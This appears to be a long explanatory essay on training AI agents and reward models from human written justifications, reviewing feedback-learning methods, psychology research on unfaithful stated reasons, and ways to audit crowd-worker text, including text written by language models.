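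Song and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the comments improves a model's answers because both tasks use the same internal representation. Otherwise, the model could get better at criticising answers without getting better at writing them. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts needs on the order of 100 attempts to learn anything reliable from the reward, but every failed attempt comes with a comment. To predict "you assumed that both speakers were honest", the model has to represent that assumption, and the reward can then teach it to avoid the mistake. Their mathematical argument covers only an idealised early stage of training, but the results on the puzzles are consistent with it.

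A similar side task can accompany training on preferences. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in the policy's own probabilities as the score. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$,

$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

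Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the scores into a predicted probability of the evaluator's choice. With $\beta = 1$, this probability is 0.8 if the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the other.

Just and colleagues add one term for the written reason $r$. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the other and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$,

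$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(R(y_w) - R(y_l)\big) - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$$

The second term falls as the policy becomes more likely to write $r$ when asked why $y_w$ is better, and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. This term does not directly make good answers more likely, so it can improve them only through what explaining a preference and answering a prompt have in common.

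On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 preferences to beat the starting model 60% of the time. Training with reasons needed 3,000, and more data raised the win rate above 66%. A model trained with reasons on 1,000 preferences wrote better answers on average than a DPO model trained on 11,000. GPT-4o judged these comparisons.

Training with reasons required fewer preferences, but each one came with a written reason. These reasons took almost no human time to produce because a language model wrote all of them. In the main experiments, it was the same Mistral model that Just and colleagues then trained. If people had to write the reasons, a fair comparison would count their time.

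Length may explain some of the result. On Orca, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, yet the DPO model's answers were more than five times as long as those of the model trained with reasons. Just and colleagues note that answers became much shorter when the reasons mentioned conciseness. The reasons may have worked as intended, by naming a feature that the policy had failed to learn from the preferences. A large part of the improvement could also come simply from learning to write shorter answers.

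They also tested bad reasons. A model trained on reasons shuffled between examples won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the original reasons, and a model trained on reasons with the opposite meaning won 10%. Bad reasons can therefore be very harmful, but the model trained on shuffled reasons probably did so badly because learning to write irrelevant text damaged it more generally. A better control would add relevant text that doesn't explain the preference, such as a summary of both answers, to test whether the explanation itself helps.

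The paper's theory is a weak argument for using human justifications. It shows that reasons can reduce the number of examples needed if, among other conditions, $H(R \mid Z)$ is small, meaning that the reason $R$ is nearly predictable once the preference $Z$ is known. But human reasons are useful because they contain information that the preference alone doesn't reveal. This information increases $H(R \mid Z)$, just as irrelevant chatter does, and so makes the condition harder to meet. The theory also applies to a model that reads the reason before predicting the preference, whereas the method trains a model to write the reason afterwards.

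A policy can also take the comment as an input. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers paired with comments, so that it learned which answers tend to receive which comments. They then prompted it for answers that would receive a positive comment, collected new comments on these and trained it again. Unfavourable comments are also useful, because they label examples of what the model should avoid. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models that learn to follow comments closely may also follow wrong ones.

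### Comments about a robot's movements

Researchers at the University of Southern California and their colleagues have tested comments with a robot arm. The first version of their work, *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* (Tien, Yang and colleagues, 2024), used only simulated people. The journal version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), added three studies with ten people in each.

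The method places movements and comments in one shared space of embeddings. Its training data consist of two trajectories, $A$ and $B$, and a sentence about how $B$ differs from $A$, such as "move faster" if $B$ is faster. The sentence doesn't imply that faster is better. With $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ for the trajectories' embeddings and $\psi$ for the sentence's, the main loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)\big)$$

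The loss is low when the comment's embedding points from $A$ towards $B$. After training, adding the embedding of "move faster" to that of a slow movement should give roughly the embedding of a faster one. In two simulated environments, the comment's embedding pointed in the right direction for 85% and 83% of new examples.

In the first study, a person watched the arm try to take a spoon from a hook without hitting a pan, and commented on the movement. The system then searched 32 recorded movements for the one whose difference from the current movement most closely matched the comment. People gave consistently positive ratings, but some needed many rounds before they were satisfied. The system also discards each comment after acting on it, and in simulation it sometimes cycled between good movements without finding the best one.

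The second study avoided this by fitting a reward model to all of a person's comments. For a comment such as "move farther from the pan", the method trains the reward model to prefer an imagined movement with the embedding $\phi + \psi$ to the actual one. It also assumes that the person chose the most useful comment available, so the imagined movement should score higher than those that other comments, such as "move faster", would have produced. Each comment therefore supplies several comparisons, but nobody has checked that the arm could make the imagined movements.

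Each person gave 20 comments and, in a separate session, 20 ordinary preferences. After every five, they rated the movement that the reward model scored highest. Ratings over the whole session were higher with comments (p < 0.05). Comments also took 11.3% less time per question, even including typing, because people watched one movement instead of two. Nine of the ten people were satisfied with the time comments took, against one for preferences, but eight found preferences convenient, against six for comments. In the third study, the system chose which movement to show next instead of picking at random, and ratings rose slightly but not significantly.

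This is good evidence that people can convey what they want more efficiently in words, but weaker evidence that those words can improve a policy. In the user studies, the system only chose among the 32 recorded movements, so the arm never learned a new one. The comments also relied on a shared space that the researchers had prepared with 321 recorded movements and 496 sentences about three features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon.

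### From a justification to a correction

A correction, such as "Move farther from the pan", describes what the robot should do next, while a justification explains why one finished attempt was better than another. Scheurer and colleagues similarly distinguish feedback, which describes how to improve an output, from explanations, which describe why it is correct.

An evaluator in the animal pen task might write, "The left player was idle." That is a good reason to prefer the right player, but an agent could stop being idle by running in circles or knocking down a villager's house. Turning the sentence into a correction requires at least four additions.

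| What is missing | Possible addition | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| When | After 70 seconds, on reaching the village | The video |
| What to do | Build a fence | The task description |
| Where | On the flat ground beside the nearest house | The evaluator, or a better attempt |
| How | The key presses and mouse movements | A policy that can already follow instructions |

The correction would then be: "When you reach the village, build a fence on the flat ground beside the nearest house instead of standing still." A program could probably find the moment when the player stopped, and the task description lists the requirements. A remark such as "the waterfall looked ugly" would be much harder to complete, because neither the video nor the task description shows what would have looked better. Unfortunately, evaluators' opinions are most needed on such matters of taste.

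The winning attempt can supply part of the correction because it shows at least one alternative. But by the time the losing player makes its mistake, it may be in a different situation from the winner, and the winner's play may not be good enough to copy.

Some methods don't need a correction. A model that predicts comments can use "the left player was idle" if it also sees what the left player did, although something else still has to teach it that idleness is bad. Luo and colleagues' method could use the sentence as a label for the whole attempt. Some methods can also use praise. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024), small models picked out desirable behaviour for agents to imitate. On three tests of following instructions, these agents outperformed agents trained by ordinary behavioural cloning. A remark that the right player found a good spot for its pen could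 similarly help select behaviour to copy.

The Minecraft justifications may also suit the robot method, because its shared space learns from sentences about how two trajectories differ, and many of the justifications describe such differences. As with ReCouPLe, someone would first have to split the justifications into separate points. The shared space would also have to represent much longer attempts.

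### Do people still need to write the reasons?

Machine-written reasons are cheaper and more convenient than human ones. The 2022 evaluators described agents that are now out of date, whereas a language model can comment on the current agent's latest actions thousands of times a day and include the time of each mistake. The results are often good, too. In Just and colleagues' experiments, training with reasons from any of three language models, each with at most eight billion parameters, worked better than plain DPO. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) had the language model Opus 4.7 play an experienced human coach. Its comments, which the agents could store as memories and skills, raised their success rate in four of five domains, by up to 13.8 percentage points.

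By contrast, a model that is given only two videos and told which one the evaluator preferred has to infer the reason. Its explanation may be plausible, but it can't add any information about this evaluator beyond the preference itself, only what the model has learned about people in general. That may be enough for a maths problem, where anyone can find the error, but it is less likely to be enough for a question of taste.

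Some evidence suggests that people notice things language models miss. In the Qwen team's test of rationale consistency, models missed most of the human reasons, though some of the models' own reasons may have been good. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its title, and reports that language-model judges failed to prefer a valid response to a corrupted one. A human critic is also likely to have different blind spots from the model, and Tayal and colleagues note that self-correction gets worse when the critic and the model have the same ones.

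None of the experiments in this section compared a policy trained on human reasons with one trained on machine-written reasons for the same preferences, so it is unknown whether human reasons work better, or by how much. The two can also be combined. For example, an evaluator could write only that the picture cut off the waterfall, and a language model could find that moment in the video and work out where the player should have stood.

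## Do people's stated reasons report what moved their choice?

People's stated reasons often don't report what influenced their choice, according to psychology experiments since the 1970s. People explain their choices readily, but they may name something that had no effect and leave out something that did. Asking for an explanation can also change the choice, often towards qualities that are easy to put into words. Both problems matter for training because human justifications are worth paying for only if they add something that a language model couldn't guess.

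### Explaining a choice by what usually matters

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their own experiments, they showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

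People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. The researchers had 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact. In another experiment, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise didn't lower their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had.

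Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a reaction by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, not by examining what happened in their own minds. They would cite a stocking's weave rather than its place on the table, because only the weave is a plausible reason to like it. If this is right, people's stated reasons should be accurate when the real cause is obvious and plausible, and an outsider should be able to guess the reasons they give.

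Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions. Students read a woman's long application to work at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The students judged her on four qualities and reported how much each detail had affected each judgment. Other people, who hadn't read the application, predicted the effects. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

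| Judgment | Students' reports and the actual effects | Students' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The students correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where it is common knowledge that grades should count, but their reports on the other three qualities were almost useless. Outsiders gave much the same answers for all four qualities. If an evaluator's reason is only what an outsider would have guessed, a language model can supply it for much less money, which weakens the case for paying people to write reasons.

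However, these correlations are less reliable than they look, because each rests on only five points, one for each detail. The 0.14 for sympathy is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9. Each point is also an average over many people, so the correlations can't show whether the students most affected by the coffee were the ones who reported it. Critics who reanalysed the experiment found clear evidence that people did have some access to their own mental processes. The outsiders also had a list of five details to consider, while a language model that watches two Minecraft videos has no such list, and the evaluator may have noticed any of a large number of details.

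Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In other cases, the detail the researchers varied may have contributed to a response without being its main cause, so people who named something else could have been right.

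The stocking experiment has drawn particular criticism. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have caused the choices. People may have compared the pairs from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it was as good as the last. In a commentary on their article, a philosopher adds that the experiment encourages people to make up a reason. No pair was better than any other, so any quality they named had to be wrong, and the result is therefore weak evidence about people who do have a reason.

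That objection seems good for many of the 2022 Minecraft comparisons. If one player builds a house and the other stands in a ditch, the evaluator has an obvious reason and will probably report it correctly. But the same commentary lists hard decisions and decisions influenced by emotion as cases where people's explanations are unreliable. A choice between two decent houses could easily be both hard and influenced by emotion. Wilson himself accepted in 2002 that the 1977 claims went too far, according to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*.

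### Defending the photograph they rejected

Nisbett and Wilson could show only that a group's reasons didn't match its behaviour. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show this for individuals. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

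People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) immediately. The figure rises to at most 26% when it includes people who said in a later interview that they had noticed something. The faces weren't especially alike, and people missed no more swaps with the more similar pairs than with the less similar ones. Even with dissimilar faces and as much time as they wanted, people immediately noticed no more than 27% of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

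Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the same emotion, detail and certainty in the reasons people gave for swapped faces as in the reasons for real choices. Some people cited features that only the new face had. For instance, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose the woman in the new photograph for her dark hair. Others cited features of the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile, when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn.

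A justification can be accurate without being faithful if it describes the thing correctly but doesn't name what moved the choice. Citing dark hair is accurate, because the woman in the photograph has it, but dark hair can't have moved anyone to choose a blonde. Someone who reads only the justification has little chance of telling whether it is faithful, since confidence and detail didn't indicate faithfulness in this experiment.

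The result has held up in other settings. In *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and Tärning, 2010), people detected no more than a third of swaps between samples of jam or tea overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* summarizes later experiments as showing that many people still miss the swap when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account.

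Choice blindness experiments can't show how often people invent reasons for choices that nobody has tampered with. Johansson and colleagues mention the view that invention is the norm, but call it a radical reading of their results. The participants may also have only slightly preferred one face to the other, in which case their choices were poor data too. Their explanations averaged under 40 characters, whereas the Minecraft evaluators had to write at least 100, though longer explanations aren't necessarily more faithful.

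### When the request changes the choice

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) found that giving reasons before judging can also change what people prefer. In the first study, 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about their choice of university subject. The ratings of the students who hadn't analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for those who had.

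In their second study, 243 students chose university courses. Some first analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Rating many attributes made students see less difference between the courses. The Minecraft evaluators did something similar when they worked through the form's comparative questions, so those questions may have affected their choices before they wrote anything.

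The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* raises several objections to the jam study. The students' ratings closely matched their own written reasons, even where they disagreed with the experts, and they may have been trying to look consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any, so they may have mixed up or forgotten the tastes. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons immediately after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to support a conclusion. The result also doesn't show that careful thought is generally harmful. The Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 people, in which those who thought about a complex choice did as well as those whom the researchers distracted.

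Agreement with experts is also a doubtful standard for a matter of taste, since someone who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore checked whether people were happy with their choices later. They showed 43 students two art posters (a Monet and a Van Gogh) and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. All of them rated the posters out of 9 and then took one home.

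| | Liking for art posters | Liking for humorous posters | Took an art poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 7.1 | 3.9 | 95% |
| Wrote reasons | 6.0 | 5.5 | 64% |

The students knew that nobody would collect their reasons, and they picked their posters with nobody watching, so embarrassment is an unlikely explanation. When a researcher phoned about three weeks later, those who had written reasons were less satisfied with their poster (p = 0.02). Wilson and colleagues think that people tend to write down what is easy to say. Someone might like a Monet without knowing why, then notice while writing that haystacks are a dull subject, and like it less. The old preference would gradually return, but only after they had chosen a cat poster instead.

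This is a small study of women at one university, and the explanation doesn't fit all of its results. Students who wrote reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied, on average, than those who took one without writing reasons. But the study is the most relevant of these experiments to fuzzy tasks, because it compares people's choices with their own later opinion rather than an expert's.

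### Style, human-likeness and other things that are hard to say

Suppose an evaluator compares two waterfalls, E and F. E is prettier and F is taller. When simply choosing, the evaluator gives looks a weight of 70% and height 30%. When they know they will have to explain themselves, height gets 60%, because it is much easier to write about. (The numbers are invented.)

| Waterfall | Looks | Height | Score when simply choosing | Score when explaining |
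|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| F | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

The evaluator would choose E if there were no text box, but having to explain the choice leads them to choose F and write that it is taller. That reason is faithful to the choice they made, and a developer who checked it against the preference would find nothing wrong.

An unfaithful reason does less lasting damage than a changed choice. If the evaluator chooses E for its looks but writes that it is in a better location, the preference is still good, and a developer who distrusts the text can discard it and train on the preference alone. Discarding the text doesn't help once the choice has changed, because the preference then favours height as well as the text.

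Judgments of beauty, style and human-likeness are probably the most exposed to this. An evaluator may feel that a player moves like a bot, perhaps because its camera turns too evenly, but be unable to say why it feels that way. They can easily write that it placed fewer blocks. If that thought then affects their choice, the agent learns to place more blocks, and the preference no longer reflects the judgment the evaluator was hired to provide.

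The effect may be weaker in the Minecraft evaluations than in the psychology experiments, because the experiments asked for reasons before ratings, while the Minecraft form asked for the overall choice first and the justification afterwards. But evaluators could expect to have to explain their choice, at least after their first comparison, and some wrote more than 100 justifications. Nobody had other evaluators judge the same videos without explaining their choices, so the size of the effect on this dataset is unknown.

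Better-informed evaluators might give more accurate reasons. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people didn't. The knowledgeable people thought of reasons that fitted what they already felt. Experts also have a larger vocabulary, as the MIT Press Reader points out about professional jam tasters. The quiz that screened the Minecraft evaluators was about the game, so passing it doesn't suggest that they were skilled at talking about architecture.

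Hiring architects would have a drawback, since they may want different houses from ordinary players. If an agent is meant to please ordinary players, an architect's clear explanation of their taste could be less useful than a player's clumsy one.

### Does asking for reasons make evaluators more careful?

Asking people for reasons can make their judgments more reliable, which is the best argument for asking even if nobody trains on the answers. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) had workers on Mechanical Turk judge how relevant web pages were to a search and support each judgment by copying out a passage from the page. Over about 10,000 judgments, they found that this improved reliability and took experienced workers almost no extra time.

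Differences between the tasks may explain why this result seems to contradict the jam study, where giving reasons made judgments worse by the experts' standard. What makes a web page relevant is usually written on the page, so looking for a passage directs attention to the right thing. The qualities that make a jam good are hard to put into words, and searching for words can draw attention away from them. McDonnell and colleagues also asked workers to point at evidence, which they could do without knowing what led to their judgments. The Minecraft equivalent would be to ask evaluators for the moment in the video that best supports their choice.

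By this reasoning, asking for justifications should improve answers about whether a pen has a gate and could harm answers about which house has more charm. The organisers of the Minecraft competition found justifications useful for catching careless workers, but removing bad answers afterwards doesn't show that the remaining evaluators looked more closely. Choice blindness is another reason for caution. Johansson and colleagues asked for an explanation after every swap, and in 87% of cases people explained the wrong photograph without noticing at the time.

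### Which uses need a faithful reason?

Whether an unfaithful reason is harmful depends on how a training method uses it. Suppose an evaluator prefers the house built by the player on the right because it looks cosy, but writes that the player on the left used the wrong blocks. If the player on the left did use the wrong blocks, the remark is true and an agent can learn to avoid them. But it would be a mistake to conclude that this evaluator cares more about blocks than cosiness.

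| What training takes from the reason | What the reason has to be |
|---|---|
| How much the evaluator cares about each quality | Faithful |
| Which quality explains this preference | Faithful |
| Which moment decided the comparison | Faithful |
| Whether an attempt broke a rule | Accurate |
| Which faults a reward model should look for | Accurate |
| What the agent should do differently | Accurate, and specific enough to act on |

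Methods that try to recover the evaluator's reward function are therefore the most vulnerable to inaccurate reasons, especially strict methods such as ReCouPLe-EC, which ties each choice to its stated reason. Basu and colleagues' model is less vulnerable because it treats the named feature as uncertain evidence, but it still assumes that people tend to name what mattered most.

A bias towards what is easy to say breaks that assumption. Suppose the height of a waterfall is so easy to mention that evaluators who care about height mention it with probability 0.9, and those who care about framing still mention height with probability 0.6. A remark about height should then make height only 1.5 times as likely as framing to be the explanation. A model that still uses the three-to-one odds from the earlier waterfall example would be overconfident. A remark about framing is now more informative,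 because it favors framing by 0.4 to 0.1, or four to one. If developers could measure how often people mention each quality regardless of its influence, they could correct for the bias instead of discarding the text.

Other methods can work even if the stated reason isn't what moved the evaluator's choice. Training the racing car with DROPJ required correct answers about whether a clip was safe, and the researchers decided how much safety should count. A generative reward model can learn from an evaluator's comment to spot a missing product name or an exceeded character limit, even if the evaluator chose the answer for its tone. An agent can also revise its work in response to a comment, whether or not the comment explains an earlier choice.

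Besides being true, a remark has to name something that people would count as a fault or a merit. "The right player jumped a lot" may be true but useless, because nobody minds jumping. The tendency that Nisbett and Wilson described may even be useful here. If evaluators explain their choices by what is supposed to matter, their reasons are evidence of shared standards, such as that a new house should match its village. But the same evaluators may still choose an impressive tower when they see one, and a developer then has to decide whether the agent should follow their stated standard or their choice.

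## How can poor or biased justifications be found?

A developer usually can't tell whether a justification is faithful, but can much more easily check whether it describes the right videos, makes true claims and fits the evaluator's choice. These checks catch a lot of bad text. They work less well on text written by a language model, which now seems to be common on at least one large platform for paid online work. Strict checks can also remove good evaluators whose tastes or writing differ from the majority's.

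### Five faults and how to test for them

| Fault | Invented example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or copied text | The same three sentences under five different pairs | Compare the text with the evaluator's other answers and with the form |
| False claim about the behaviour | "The left player's pen has a gate", when it has none | Check the video, or other evaluators' answers about that video |
| Reason that contradicts the choice | "The right player did everything better", with left chosen | Hide the choice and ask a reader to guess it from the text |
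| Reason too general to use | "The left player did a better job of the task" | Ask a reader which of four pairs of videos the text describes |
| Text from a language model | Fluent praise that mentions nothing in the video | Record typing, pasting and time taken, and compare workers' answers |

Copied text is the easiest problem to find. Milani and colleagues rejected work from, for example, workers who gave the same answer to every task. But identical answers don't prove carelessness. If two of the worst agents stand still in three different villages, an honest evaluator may write "neither player did anything" three times.

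Comparing evaluators' answers about the same video is a quick way to find false claims in the Minecraft data. Each video probably appears in eight or more comparisons, so several evaluators will have answered the same direct questions about it. If seven of them ticked the box for a gate and one wrote that there was no gate, that one evaluator is probably wrong. But *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, warns that annotators can all agree and still be mistaken. For example, everyone who followed the waterfall form's outdated instructions could wrongly agree that a player never took a picture.

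As another check, Milani and colleagues recommend looking at the form scores of the agent that pressed keys at random, which should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village. Written reasons can be checked the same way, since an evaluator who praises this agent for building a tidy house probably didn't watch the video. A developer could add a few pairs that include this agent to catch such evaluators.

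A reader who guesses the evaluator's choice from the written reason should be able to guess a draw, and shouldn't treat every criticism of the winner as a contradiction. "The right player built a house but used the wrong blocks" is still a reason to prefer the right player if the left one built nothing. When the reason and the choice do conflict, the evaluator may have mixed up left and right in either one. It is safer to leave both out of training unless the evaluator can say which is wrong.

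The test for general text needs four pairs from the same task. Otherwise, a reader could match the text to its pair just by recognizing the task, such as building a waterfall or an animal pen. A reader who guesses will be right 25% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about a single justification but stronger evidence about an evaluator who has written 50. Text that fails may still be true, but an agent can't learn anything from it beyond the evaluator's preference, which the developer can keep.

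### A worked audit

The record below is an illustration. It has the same fields as a house comparison in the BASALT dataset, but the videos, the answers and the text are all invented. The village is in a desert and its houses are sandstone. The evaluator chose the left player and wrote:

> The left player built a proper house with a door and a roof, and it matched the style of the village. The right player used the wrong blocks and damaged a farm. Left seemed more human and was better overall.

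On the form, the evaluator answered "left" for the structure most like a house, the more appropriate blocks and the better-looking house. They answered "right" for avoiding unnecessary blocks and seeming human-like, and "draw" for location and style. They didn't mark either player as having harmed the village.

The first step is to split the written justification into individual reasons. The next is to compare each reason with the evaluator's own answers and then with the video.

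| Atomic reason | Answers on the form | Video | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left's house has a door | Fit: left's looks more like a house | Left places a door at 2:05 | Keep |
| Left's house has a roof | Fit: left's looks more like a house | The roof covers only half the house | Drop |
| Left's house matches the village | Conflict: draw on style | Sandstone walls, but an unusual shape | Set aside |
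| Right used the wrong blocks | Fit: left's blocks are more appropriate | Right builds with dirt from 1:40 to 4:00 | Keep, with the times |
| Right damaged a farm | Conflict: no harm ticked | Right tramples wheat at 5:12 | Keep, with the time |
| Left seemed more human | Conflict: right seemed more human | Can't settle it | Drop |
| Left was better overall | Fit: left is better overall | Nothing to check | Drop, as it only repeats the choice |

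Three of the seven reasons remain. In the farm example, the text was right and the evaluator had missed a box on the form, so the form should not automatically overrule the text. The remark about style might be worth a second opinion, since the evaluator may have thought both houses matched the village.

We can keep the evaluator's preference because all three remaining reasons favour the left player. These reasons are accurate enough to teach a reward model which faults to detect, but the audit hasn't shown which of them, if any, influenced the evaluator's choice.

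The evaluator also thought that the right player was better at avoiding unnecessary blocks, but didn't mention this in the text. One omission means little, but a pattern over thousands of records would be informative. Milani and colleagues suggest using the form's questions to find out which factors influence overall judgments most. A developer could then compare those factors with the ones people write about. If the answers about looks predicted the overall choice much better than the answers about blocks, but most of the text was about blocks, the text would be a poor guide to how much each quality mattered. This comparison could also mislead, because an evaluator who already prefers the left player may answer "left" to every question.

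Checking every claim against the videos by hand could easily take as long as the original evaluations, which took 273 hours. A language model could split the text into claims and compare them with the form, and people could then check the conflicts and a random sample of the rest.

### When a language model wrote the text

The BASALT evaluations probably contain almost no machine-written text, because the organisers collected them between November 2022 and January 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that November. ChatGPT also couldn't watch videos at the time, though a worker could have used it to stretch a short opinion to 100 characters.

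Six months later, the organisers would have found poor justifications harder to detect. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers hired to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. The estimate was based on the workers' keystrokes and a program that classified the text.

A follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested ways to prevent this on Prolific, a similar platform aimed at researchers. In July 2023, it divided 720 people among nine versions of the summarising task. Without restrictions, an estimated 27.6% used a language model. Asking people directly not to use one and showing them the abstract as an image reduced this to 15.9%. Asking them to write "in your own words" made almost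 no difference.

Asking people afterwards is unreliable, too. In 31 cases, the researchers had strong evidence that a person had used a language model, such as an impossibly fast answer or leftovers from the ChatGPT website. Only 11 of those people admitted it.

More recent measurements differ widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports the results of running the same five-minute survey with about 50 people on each of two platforms. Its detection rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. The samples are small and the survey didn't involve watching videos, so the exact figures may not apply to Minecraft. Still, every participant had an approval rate above 98%, which suggests that the similar threshold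 of 99% used by the BASALT organisers no longer offers much protection.

Researchers often judge by style whether an answer was machine-written. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers. Forty-four had noticed machine-written answers. Of these, 64% had relied on an AI-like writing style and 43% on text that was too fluent or too generic, while only five people had used an automatic detector. People who write well are especially likely to look suspicious. The paper mentions the risk of punishing honest workers and losing good data because of unreliable signs.

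This risk is greater when machine-written text is rare. Consider a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 5% of human text. If a language model wrote 8% of 1,000 justifications, the detector flags 64 of those 80 and 46 of the 920 human ones, so 42% of the flagged workers wrote their own. If the share is 83.7%, only about 1% of them did. The detector would be reasonable to use on a platform with the higher share, but very unfair to workers on one with the lower share.

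Detectors also need examples of text that people certainly wrote. Veselovsky and colleagues trained theirs on summaries written before language models became popular. The BASALT justifications could serve the same purpose for a new round of Minecraft evaluations, since they answer the same questions in the same format.

A worker can use a language model and still write a useful justification, for example by watching the videos, noting three differences and asking the model to fix the grammar. The justification is spoiled if the model invents the reasons. A specific, correct detail used to be good evidence that a person had watched the videos, but current models can examine video frames. If a model makes the observations too, the text may pass every check for accuracy even though the developer has paid a person for a model's opinion.

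### Checking reasons by hiding the evidence

Some projects ask people to mark the passages that support their answer instead of writing free text. A program can then test the marks by hiding parts of the input, as Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) did in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They used six text datasets in which people had either marked the evidence or supplied labels that indicated it.

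The marks are sufficient if a model can make the same prediction from them alone. They are comprehensive if hiding them takes the prediction away. Let $p$ be the model's probability for its original prediction when it sees everything, $p_m$ when it sees only the marked parts and $p_u$ when it sees only the unmarked parts. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max(0,\, p - p_m), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \max(0,\, p - p_u)$$

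Suppose a reward model for a Minecraft task predicts with probability 0.75 that an evaluator will prefer waterfall A. The evaluator marks the last two seconds of each video. With only those seconds, the probability is 0.70, and without them it is 0.55. The sufficiency is 0.95 and the comprehensiveness is 0.20.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what the model would predict with no input. If that prediction is 0.50, an empty set of marks has a sufficiency of 0.75, and no set of marks can have a comprehensiveness above 0.25. Carton and colleagues rescale both measures to allow for this. The sufficiency becomes $(0.95 - 0.75)/(1 - 0.75)$ and the comprehensiveness becomes $0.20/0.25$. Both equal 0.8, so the final seconds account for most of the model's prediction.

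The measures revealed several kinds of incomplete marking in the real datasets. One person marked an insult in a Wikipedia comment but missed a second one, so hiding the marked insult hardly changed the model's prediction. Another marked an album's release date but not its title, so the model could not match the date to the album.

Carton and colleagues also tested whether human marks made RoBERTa, a language model, more accurate. They compared a model that saw the whole text with models that saw only the marked parts, and the result depended on the task.

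| Dataset | Task | Quality of the marks, judged by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Check a claim against Wikipedia | Strong |
| MultiRC | Answer questions about a passage | Strong |
| Movie | Classify a long film review as positive or negative | Strong |
| E-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | Mixed |
| SST | Classify a short snippet of a film review | Poor |
| WikiAttack | Find personal attacks in comments | Poor |

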